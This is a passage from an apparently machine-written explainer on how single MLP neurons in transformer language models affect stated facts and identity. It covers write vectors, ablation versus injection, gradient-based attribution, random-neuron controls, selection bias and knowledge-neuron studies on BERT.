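# How Strongly a Single MLP Neuron Can Change a Language Model's Stated Facts and Identity

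## What one feed-forward neuron does in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word), adding it to the text and predicting again. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of thousands of small units called MLP neurons. A mid-sized model has about half a million of them in total.

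To find where a language model stores facts, researchers have altered its feed-forward neurons one at a time. They switch a neuron off, force it on or change its weights, then ask the model for the capital of France or the name of the company that made it. Sometimes the answer changes. Interpreting these results requires some knowledge of how a neuron's output affects the answer, and the arithmetic is short enough to write out.

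### From tokens to scores

The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 entries. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector the residual stream, the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Every later layer can read what a layer adds, unless a layer in between cancels it by adding the opposite.

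The feed-forward layer works on each token separately, and only attention moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. So when a model reads "The capital of France is", a neuron that responds to "France" changes the vector at "France", and attention must carry the effect to "is", where the model produces the answer.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector, rescaling it to a standard size, and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a logit, the score for that token as the next one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

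### The neuron and its write vector

Qwen2.5 and many other recent models use a gated form of feed-forward layer, which the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists under the name SwiGLU. Call the normalised residual stream at one token x. The layer computes

a(x) = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

MLP(x) = W_down a(x)

W_gate and W_up are matrices with one row for each neuron. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function that barely changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The result, a(x), contains each neuron's activation on this token as a single number. W_down maps a(x) back to a vector the size of the residual stream.

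Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector. The second line is therefore the same as

MLP(x) = a_1(x) d_1 + a_2(x) d_2 + … + a_n(x) d_n

where d_i is column i of W_down. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, put it this way for a smaller Qwen model: neuron i adds a_i(x) d_i to the residual stream. The column d_i is the neuron's write vector. Training fixes its direction, and from then on the text affects only how far the neuron pushes along that line, and which way.

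A gated neuron has two reading vectors, its row in W_gate and its row in W_up. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a strong activation requires a strong match with the gate vector, but its sign comes from the W_up vector. The same neuron can therefore add its write vector in one context and subtract it in another, so "turning a neuron up" is ambiguous until one knows the sign its activation normally takes. Gerstner and Schütze also compared reading and writing directions across 12 models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Neurons that write roughly the direction they detect dominate in the early and middle layers, while later layers lean towards neurons that write the opposite direction. Their explanation is that the early neurons enrich the model's representation of a concept, which is one of the first steps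 in recalling a fact.

The architecture table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-7B as having 28 layers with 18,944 neurons each, or 530,432 in total. Each neuron has 3 × 3,584 = 10,752 weights, a little over one millionth of the model's 7.62 billion. The larger Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, with about 123 billion parameters, has 88 layers of 28,672 neurons according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), or roughly 2.5 million in total.

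### Feed-forward layers as memories

Why would anyone expect one unit out of half a million to hold a fact? The idea goes back largely to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They proposed treating each neuron as an entry in a memory. The reading vector is the key, which matches some pattern in the text so far, and the write vector is the value, which favours the tokens likely to come next. (Their model had an older, ungated layer with a single reading vector per neuron, but the picture carries over.)

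They tested the keys on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13 responded to fragments ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to passages about television shows. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, often just a shared last word.

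The evidence on values was weaker. The team converted each write vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top token matched the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest trigger. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In higher layers the agreement rose to 3.5% of neurons, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. The layer's output also combined the contributions of many neurons, which fits poorly with the idea of one neuron per fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every single neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

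In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied concepts rather than specific next words. They had annotators look at the 30 tokens that each sampled write vector favoured most. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators linked 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. By then, the view of feed-forward layers as memories had led researchers to coin the term "knowledge neuron" for a neuron that an attribution method links to one particular fact. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2022) sketch this history in *Kformer*.

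### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron's contribution can reach the logits by two routes. On the direct route the write vector simply stays in the residual stream until the end, where the model takes its dot product with each token's stored vector. If e_Paris and e_Rome are those stored vectors, the neuron's direct push on the gap between the two logits is

a_i(x) × (e_Paris − e_Rome) · d_i

up to the rescaling in the final normalisation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues split this kind of score into a fixed part, which depends only on the weights, and the activation, which depends on the text. One can compute it without any experiment on the model.

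The indirect route runs through later layers, where the added vector may raise or lower the activations of other neurons, or change what information attention moves and where. No one-line formula captures these effects, so measuring them requires changing the neuron and running the rest of the model. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this approach to gender bias in language models, treating individual neurons as intermediaries between a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and the model's preference among continuations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the definitions now in general use. A component's total effect is the result of changing it and letting everything downstream respond. The direct effect counts only the path straight to the output, and the indirect effect counts all other paths. When they compared direct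 and total effects for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the two disagreed in most layers, so a large direct effect is a poor predictor of what happens when the component is removed.

A neuron's token position and layer largely determine the balance between its direct and indirect effects on the answer. The neuron that responds at "France" in the earlier prompt has no direct effect, because the model computes the answer's logits from the residual stream at "is". Late neurons at the last token have few layers between them and the output. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a study of how a model adds numbers, 84% of the neurons with the largest direct effects were after layer 18. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports that entity cells, neurons that respond consistently to one named person, place or thing, are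 mostly in the first few layers, so nearly all of the model's layers come between them and the answer.

A neuron can also affect the output through the normalisation step. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", final-layer neurons whose write vectors are long but point in directions that have little direct effect on any token's logit. When such a neuron is active, the residual stream gets longer, normalisation divides everything by a bigger number, and all the logits shrink together. The model becomes less sure of its answer, but the ranking of the candidates hardly changes, so the neuron can change the model's probabilities considerably with very little effect on what it states. In GPT-2 Small, holding the normalisation factor fixed substantially changed the measured effect of six entropy neurons, but made no significant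 difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same layer. In some cases, an entropy neuron's direct effect was only a small fraction of its total effect. They found neurons of this kind in several model families, at sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

### When a lower score changes the answer

Even a neuron that favours one answer over another may not change which answer the model states. As an invented example, suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and choosing only between Paris and Rome. The margin m is the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome, so the probability of Paris is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Suppose removing a certain neuron lowers the margin by 1.2.

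If the margin starts at 3.0, it falls to 1.8, and the probability of Paris drops from 95% to 86%, so the model still answers Paris. If the margin starts at 0.8, it falls to −0.4, the probability of Paris drops from 69% to 40%, and the model answers Rome. The neuron lowers the margin by 1.2 in both cases. Whether the answer changes depends on the starting margin, which depends on the rest of the network.

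This makes a count of flipped answers hard to interpret. Modest pushes will flip many answers when the experimenter tests facts the model barely knows, but the same pushes may flip none when the facts are famous capitals. Reporting the change in the margin avoids this problem, although readers still need the flips to know what the model will actually say. In longer answers, a small push can change much more than one word. Koltcov and colleagues note that when a model always takes the most probable token, changing even one choice changes all the text after it.

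The arithmetic is the same for factual and identity outputs. Factual outputs are the model's statements about the world, such as a capital city or a person's profession, while identity outputs are its statements about itself, including its name, its maker, and whether it is an AI. Identity questions are harder to score because "I'm an assistant" and "I am a language model" are both ordinary replies to "What are you?" but share hardly any tokens. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which words count as a change.

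### Switching off, forcing and rewriting

Ablation means setting a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average over ordinary text, while the model runs. Setting it to the average, as Stolfo and colleagues did, changes the residual stream by (ā_i − a_i(x)) d_i, where ā_i is the mean activation. Ablation measures what the neuron normally contributes on a given prompt. If the activation is already zero, setting it to zero changes nothing, however powerful the neuron's write vector is.

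Injection means setting the neuron's activation to a chosen value, or adding a multiple of its write vector to the residual stream. It tests what the neuron can do when forced, possibly at a strength that never occurs in ordinary text. A successful injection shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not that the model relies on this neuron without intervention, since other neurons may write similar vectors.

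Yona and colleagues used injection together with negative ablation, a less familiar method that multiplies the activation by a negative number. Despite its name, negative ablation is partly a forcing experiment. If the invented neuron's effect on the margin is proportional to its activation (a generous assumption), multiplying the activation by −3 removes the neuron's contribution of 1.2 and adds three times as much in the opposite direction, a change of 4.8 in all. The secure margin of 3.0 becomes −1.8, and the probability of Paris falls to 14%, compared with 86% after plain removal. Someone who reads the negative ablation result as evidence of what removal would do will badly overestimate the neuron's normal role.

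A single-neuron rewrite changes the neuron's weights for every later prompt. The simplest form is the pruning that Koltcov and colleagues describe, which permanently ablates the neuron by setting its rows in W_gate and W_up and its column in W_down to zero. A more ambitious rewrite gives the neuron a new pattern to detect and a new vector to write. The neuron's earlier function then hardly matters, except that it is lost. Such a rewrite tests how much one can fit into the neuron's 10,752 weights. The result is evidence about the capacity of a neuron in that position, not about where the model originally stored the fact.

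### Why one neuron serves several patterns

All three interventions are harder because a neuron rarely has only one function. In the Wikipedia model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied, annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. One neuron in layer 5 responded both to text ending in the word "press", as in pressing a button, and to text about the news media. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes them as widespread.

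Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. A model has more features to represent than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each neuron takes part in several features. Some crowding is inevitable in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 148 times as many neurons as its residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' write vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. But the survey calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that features with completely separate directions can still produce polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

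Switching off a neuron that contributes to one fact also removes its contribution to everything else it responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found this even for neurons selected as important to a specific concept. It also found that each concept tended to occupy its own range of a neuron's activation values. Intervening only within the target concept's range reduced the disturbance to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with masking the whole neuron.

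Neurons can still be a useful unit of study. Many researchers have preferred sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give equally sparse descriptions of what a model is doing. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. In questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step, and steering them changed the model's answer.

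## How a neuron is chosen and its effect measured

Most experiments on single neurons test only a handful of the hundreds of thousands in a model. Researchers first score the neurons with a method that takes little compute, then intervene on the highest scorers and observe the output. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes this sequence as a template that began with work on knowledge neurons and spread to studies of bias, culture and individual languages. Poor scoring can leave out neurons with large effects, while a badly designed intervention can make neurons with small effects seem important.

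### Removing every neuron in turn

The most direct method needs no score. Let M be whatever the experimenter measures, such as the margin between two answers. The effect of forcing neuron i to the value v on prompt x is

E_i(v) = M(x, with a_i set to v) − M(x)

An exhaustive sweep sets v to zero and computes this for every neuron, which takes one run of the model per neuron and prompt. Qwen2.5-7B needs 530,432 runs per prompt, which take about an hour and a half on hardware that can process 100 short prompts a second. One layer takes about three minutes. Treating each token position separately multiplies the number of runs by the prompt's length in tokens. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

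A sweep misses neurons that are inactive on the prompt, and its ranking may be mostly noise. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed neurons from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting that reasoning. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, below a measurement floor of 0.0001 that Mishra estimated from disturbances the size of rounding errors. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the prompts had a correlation of only 0.059, compared with 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons.

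These are averages over many maths problems, though. A neuron that responds to one person's name could have a large effect on the few prompts with that name but barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues noted this problem with their own measure and saw a few instances of it.

Removing neurons in groups takes fewer runs than removing them one at a time. One such method, delta debugging, repeatedly splits a group to find the part responsible for an effect. Several of the group methods that Kramár and colleagues tested assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. This assumption failed in Mishra's model. The individual effects summed to a negative number in each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, but removing the whole group had a positive effect in 45 of them.

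### Estimating the effect from gradients

The gradient ∂M/∂a_i is the rate at which M changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for all neurons at once. Multiplying it by the size of the planned change gives an estimate of the effect:

E_i(v) ≈ (v − a_i(x)) × ∂M/∂a_i

In attribution patching, v is the neuron's activation on a matched prompt. For example, Kramár and colleagues paired a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every neuron in the model. When v = 0, the estimate becomes −a_i × ∂M/∂a_i, the negative of activation times gradient.

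The estimate assumes that M changes linearly with the neuron's activation, and it can fail completely where M is curved. For example, suppose the probability of the right answer depends on one neuron as P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2a − 3))), and the neuron's activation a is 5. The probability is 0.999 and the curve is almost flat there, so activation times gradient is only 0.009, but removing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.95. If the experimenter uses the log-odds instead, which are 2a − 3, the relationship is linear and the estimate is exact. The choice of measure can therefore determine which neurons become candidates.

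Integrated gradients address the curvature by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for a network's inputs. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, adapted it to neurons in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks:

Attr_i = a_i × ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂a_i, evaluated at αa_i) dα

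Here P is the probability of the correct answer, and Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. If only neuron i moves along the path, the integral is P with the neuron minus P without it, and removing the neuron gives that number with less computation. The method saves time only when many neurons move together and share the same passes. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact, for nine prompts and a model with 36,864 neurons, which is far too fast for them to have computed a separate path for each neuron. The scores of neurons that move together still add up to their joint effect, a property called completeness, but an individual score is no longer the exact effect of removing that neuron.

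For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded neurons that appeared in too few paraphrases of the same fact, starting with a threshold of 70% and adjusting it until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. Their average of about four therefore depends partly on these settings.

A newer method, RelP, replaces the network's nonlinear functions with linear ones that give the same output on the prompt. Arora and colleagues needed one backward pass for RelP and ten for integrated gradients, and RelP found smaller sets of neurons that accounted for the same behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) compared the two methods on a one-billion-parameter model, where they agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely on gradients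 and may miss the same neurons. The study used the scores only to choose which neurons to test causally.

The gradient estimate can miss a neuron that raises an answer's score directly but lowers it through later layers, because a small error in either effect can make the estimated total vanish. Two of the worst misses that Kramár and colleagues corrected were neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects. Their correction recomputes the gradient with one layer blocked at a time, which takes an extra backward pass per layer.

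They also recommend intervening on the candidate neurons to test them, starting with the highest score. This identifies neurons that were scored too high, but it can miss neurons that were scored too low. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining neurons and compare the runs whose subsets include a given neuron with the runs whose subsets don't, which gives an upper bound on what the search has missed. Later experiments on forcing neurons found effective ones that gradient-based scoring had missed.

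In Mishra's model, the rank correlation between attribution patching scores and the measured effects of removal was 0.65, too low to pass Mishra's check. Part of the shortfall may come from the removal effects, because a score can't reliably predict their ranking if it changes from one measurement to the next.

### Comparing matched prompts

Contrastive screening is used to find neurons whose activation changes between two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest. The simplest score is the difference in neuron i's activation, a_i(x) − a_i(x′), which requires two forward passes and no gradients. The stability score for entity cells is related, but it measures whether a neuron's activation is consistently unusual across prompts about one entity.

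A neuron's activation alone is a poor guide to its influence. When Dai and colleagues switched off neurons selected by raw activation, the probability of the correct answer fell by 1.5% on average, compared with 29% for neurons selected by integrated gradients.

A better version also takes the write vector into account. If the two prompts lead to answers A and B, one can score each neuron by

(a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) × (e_A − e_B) · d_i

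This is the direct effect of the difference in activation, before the final normalisation. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used a score of this kind alongside a gradient score. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to pick a number between 1 and 30, and compared its activations with those for other ranges. The neuron they selected ranked first by gradient but 31st by contrast. They kept only the top 20 from each list, so contrast alone would have missed it. They also searched only the last quarter of the layers, so their result provides little evidence about earlier ones.

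### An audit of attribution scores

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested scoring methods on five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers set whole rows of the weight matrices to zero, starting with the rows a method ranked least important. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. With a good ranking, deleting many rows should raise perplexity only slightly.

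The study compared seven methods: random choice, weight size, weight size combined with typical input size (called Wanda), average activation, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, a relative of RelP) and a combination of the last two. Deleting the 30% of rows ranked least important raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 10.6 to 98 with integrated gradients, 830 with LRP and 66 with the combination. Perplexity rose to about 140,000 with average activation and about 760,000 with random choice. The attribution methods were clearly better, although even a perplexity of 66 means the model is badly damaged.

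Consistency was a misleading sign of quality. Wanda gave almost identical rankings from 8 text samples and from 128, with a correlation of 0.9998, yet its deletions raised perplexity to 360,000. LRP was the least consistent of the methods checked this way, with a correlation of 0.913, but its deletions did far less damage.

Some of LRP's advantage may come from choosing the right layers. When Eswar and colleagues deleted random rows but kept LRP's number of deletions in each layer, perplexity was 459, lower than with LRP's own choices. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the method itself, so integrated gradients did identify individual rows whose deletion did less damage than deleting random ones.

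The audit is weaker evidence about single neurons than it appears. Zeroing a row of W_gate or W_up silences one MLP neuron, but zeroing a row of W_down removes one entry of the layer's output, and the audit also included attention weights. It deleted roughly 400,000 rows at a time, and a method can rank rows well in bulk while still ranking an ineffective neuron first.

### Replacement values and token positions

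After picking a candidate neuron, the experimenter chooses a value to force on it. Zero is simple, but the neuron may rarely take that value, while its average keeps the activation in its usual range. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several choices on units in attention layers. Replacing the activations of half these units in Mistral 7B lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 60% to 51% with each unit's most common value, 50% with its average and 48% with zero. Values from random or machine-generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. The paper's explanation is that a replacement both removes information and adds noise. The activations of MLP neurons have differently shaped distributions, so the ranking of these choices may not hold for them.

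Patching in the activation from a matched prompt tests only whether the neuron carries the difference between the two prompts. If the neuron is equally active on both, patching changes nothing, even when the neuron is essential to both answers. Multiplying the activation by a negative number reverses the neuron's contribution, and setting the activation to zero can raise it if it was negative, as with Huang and Liu's neuron, which had an activation of −9.86 on one prompt.

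The token position also matters. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, while Yona and colleagues scaled entity cells at every position but injected them at one. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, zeroed the same 12 neurons throughout the text and, in a separate test, only at the last token of the final number. Intervening at every position also changes the neuron's effect on unrelated words, so it is more likely to cause general damage. Intervening at one position reduces that risk but may miss the token where the neuron acts.

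### How the measure alters the verdict

Huang and Liu report a real case similar to the invented Paris and Rome example. They changed one neuron just before the model gave its number, then measured the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit after the model had written "1". On one prompt, the log-odds fell from 0.39 to −0.05, and the answer changed from 17 to 15. On a differently worded prompt, the same change to the neuron lowered the log-odds from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. Counting changed answers gives one success and one failure, although the log-odds fell by similar amounts, 0.44 and 0.36.

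A margin can also mislead, because it depends on which rival answer is used. In the case where 15 won, a slightly smaller dose raised the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.40 but lowered the probability of 17 from 0.60 to 0.49. An experimenter who compared 17 only with 23 would have concluded that the neuron promoted 17. Kramár and colleagues used the log-probability of the correct token instead, partly because many prompts have more than one plausible alternative.

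Other studies use looser criteria. Yona and colleagues count an injection as successful if the first token of a correct answer is among the five most probable next tokens. This detects knowledge the model is close to expressing, but the model may still write something else. Checking only the first token can also mislead, because "New" could begin either "New Delhi" or "New York".

Scoring the full generated answer avoids both problems and comes closest to measuring what a user would see, but it takes more compute and requires a rule for judging free text.

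With models that reason in writing, the experimenter must also decide which part of the output to score. The final answer usually appears in the reasoning already, so the model can copy it with almost no uncertainty. Mishra found that scoring the final answer therefore left little to measure. When Mishra chose which attention heads to delete using final-answer scores, two small models lost 28 and 32 percentage points more accuracy than when the scores came from the reasoning text. An experiment on facts could have the same problem if the intervention begins only after the model has written the answer, such as "Paris", in its reasoning.

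The prompts can matter as much as the formula. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, measured how strongly code models distinguish Python from other languages. With the same models and measure, the difference was about 1.6 on specially built prompts but 0.01 on ordinary code, which left almost nothing for an intervention to change.

### Controls

The simplest control is to repeat the intervention on random neurons. When Huang and Liu zeroed their chosen neuron and asked the model for a number between 1 and 40, the share of sampled replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%. For comparison, they zeroed 100 random neurons whose write vectors had the same norm as the chosen neuron's. None of these interventions raised the model's probability of 17 by more than 0.003.

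Control neurons matched only on weight norm make a weak comparison. Zeroing a neuron changes the residual stream by −a_i d_i, where a_i is the neuron's activation and d_i is its output weight vector. This change has length |a_i| × ‖d_i‖, and matching the weight norm equalises only ‖d_i‖. If the chosen neuron has an activation of −9.86 and a control has one of 0.05, removing the chosen neuron changes the stream about 200 times as much, so the control mostly shows that a tiny change has a tiny effect.

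A stronger control matches the size of the actual write. The experimenter picks a change δ_c for the control neuron so that

|δ_c| × ‖d_c‖ = |δ_i| × ‖d_i‖

Both interventions then change the residual stream by the same amount and differ only in direction. Huang and Liu made this comparison with one control neuron. On six prompts not used to choose the target, the target moved the log-odds of 17 over 23 by an average of 0.53, and the control moved them by an average of 0.065. But across all 18 prompts, the control also moved the log-odds in the direction predicted for the target on 20 of 36 trials, and in the opposite direction on only two. Its effects on the other 14 trials were too small to count.

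One control neuron is too few to show how much such effects vary. In Eswar and colleagues' data, deleting a random 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows gave a perplexity of 101 in one case and 5,647 in another. Kumar and colleagues used 30 random sets of components for each comparison and corrected for the number of comparisons, but those components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, not single neurons.

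For claims about entities, a neuron that belongs to another entity is a better control than a random one. It probably sits in a similar layer and also has a strong effect, so using it tests whether the particular entity matters. Yona and colleagues injected neurons belonging to the wrong entity and, separately, tried a generic "average entity" vector with no neuron added. In each condition, the correct answer reached the top five in 1.8% of cases.

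Unrelated prompts test whether the intervention damages the model's answers in general. Huang and Liu checked arithmetic, copying and comparison questions, and the answers remained correct. In a larger arithmetic test, probabilities changed little on average, but a minority of questions were sensitive to the intervention. Testing only a few easy questions, which the model already answers correctly with high probability, can therefore make an intervention look more specific than it is.

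### Why the best of many looks too good

Picking the largest of many noisy measurements favours neurons whose effects were overestimated by chance. Suppose none of 500,000 neurons has any real effect on a margin, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest error will be about 4.7 standard deviations above zero on average, so the best neuron will appear to change the margin by about 0.47. Its expected effect on new prompts is still zero. On the prompts used to select it, its measured effect would also easily exceed those of 100 random control neurons.

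Even when a neuron's effect is real, choosing the neuron for its large measured effect usually means the effect will be smaller on fresh prompts. Suppose the neurons' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, with the same measurement error of 0.1. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.112, and the largest is about 0.53. On average, only 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.1²), or one fifth, of that is real, so the effect on fresh prompts would be about 0.11. Actual neurons don't fit this distribution, since most have almost no effect and a few have large ones, so the shrinkage varies from case to case.

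Choosing the best dose for each case can likewise inflate the success rate. Suppose an ineffective injection has a 5% chance of putting the right answer in the top five by accident. With nine independent tries, the chance of at least one accidental success is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Neighbouring doses tend to give similar results, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 5% unless all nine doses succeed and fail together. Yona and colleagues chose the dose separately for each entity from a small grid, and acknowledge that this "can be optimistic" compared with a fixed dose. A fair control also keeps the best result from the same set of doses.

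The remedy is to settle on the neuron, dose and measure first, then test them on prompts not used to choose them. Arora and colleagues selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. Huang and Liu tried 20 new wordings of their number question. The 16 that were usable for Qwen3-4B gave the rise from 2% to 77%. On wordings they had already used while exploring, the share rose only from 25% to 57%, so there was no sign that the choice of wordings had inflated the result. However, they had used the range of 1 to 40 in choosing the neuron, so this was not an independent test of that range.

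The size of the search can also change the conclusion. Kumar and colleagues looked for small sets of components that control a code model's choice of language. When they kept the top 12 components as candidates, 1 of 15 searches found a set that beat the random controls, compared with 6 of 15 when they kept the top 40.

### Questions to ask of a single-neuron claim

- How many neurons did the researchers search, in which layers, and could their score have missed neurons that act indirectly?
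- Did they remove the neuron, force it to a value or reverse its sign, and what is its usual activation on these prompts?
- Did they intervene at one token or throughout the text?
- Does "success" mean a shift in probability, a place in the top five or a different written answer?
- How large was the starting margin, and against which rival answer?
- Did the control neurons disturb the residual stream as much as the target did, and did they get the same choice of doses?
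- Does the effect hold on new prompts at a dose fixed in advance, while answers to unrelated questions stay the same?

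## Neurons tied to a fact or a relation

Research on neurons for specific facts began with BERT and fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's place of birth. Each relation had an average of 8.6 wordings.

Comparing scores across the different wordings filtered out neurons that detect one particular phrase, since these should score highly only on prompts that contain it. A neuron that helps produce "Dublin" whenever the question is about Ireland's capital should score highly on nearly all the prompts. About four neurons per fact passed this filter, and most were in the top layers.

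### Switching off a fact's neurons

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 or rise to about 0.79. At 0.43, the correct answer may well still be the most probable one, and Dai and colleagues did not report how often BERT's answer changed in this experiment.

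Both results are for small groups of neurons. For individual neurons, the paper gives little more than their positions. The two neurons for Ireland and Dublin are number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10. The fact that Kuwait is in Asia has four neurons. Dai and colleagues switched off each group together, so one neuron could account for most of the effect, or each could contribute a little.

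They also checked which texts activate the neurons. Among web sentences that mention both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons' average activation was 5.77 for "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but −0.30 for one about what visitors can enjoy in the city. So the neurons respond to more than the two names appearing together. However, the first sentence shares the word "capital" with the test prompt, so it is hard to tell whether the neurons respond to the relation or to its usual wording.

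Across all the facts, average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mention both halves of a fact and 0.019 on sentences collected for the first half alone. This comparison is also weak, because the hidden word was the answer in the first set and a random word in the second. The neurons might be active whenever the missing word should be a city, or whatever type of word the relation requires.

### The same search applied to grammar

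In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding where a model stores facts to a case with no fact to store, the agreement between a noun and the determiner before it. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They put each of the 283 different combinations of determiner and noun in these pairs into all 1,000 sentences, then searched BERT for neurons.

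Neuron 1094 in layer 9 passed the filter for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 passed for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of those with "that", and none with "these" or "those".

Niu and colleagues then switched off each of these neurons by itself, a test that Dai and colleagues had not reported. Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words in general, including "both" and "several", which had not been used in the search. It also raised the probability of most singular words. Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect. This is good evidence that a single MLP neuron can contribute noticeably to a grammatical distinction across many sentences.

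Facts and grammar also looked alike in how consistently the same neurons scored highly. To measure this, Niu and colleagues scaled each prompt's list of attribution scores to length one, stacked the n lists into a matrix and computed

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value. R² is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are all at right angles to one another. Six sets of determiner sentences had values between 0.55 and 0.67, and six factual relations had values between 0.26 and 0.68.

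The original rule counted a neuron as a knowledge neuron for a fact only if it appeared in 70% of the paraphrases. For people's fields of work, this left an average of 0.17 neurons per fact, so most facts had none. The search reached its target of two to five neurons only after the requirement had dropped to about 52%. Because the search lowers the requirement until it finds a few neurons, their small number is weak evidence that the model stores the fact in so few places.

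### Large shifts, few changed answers

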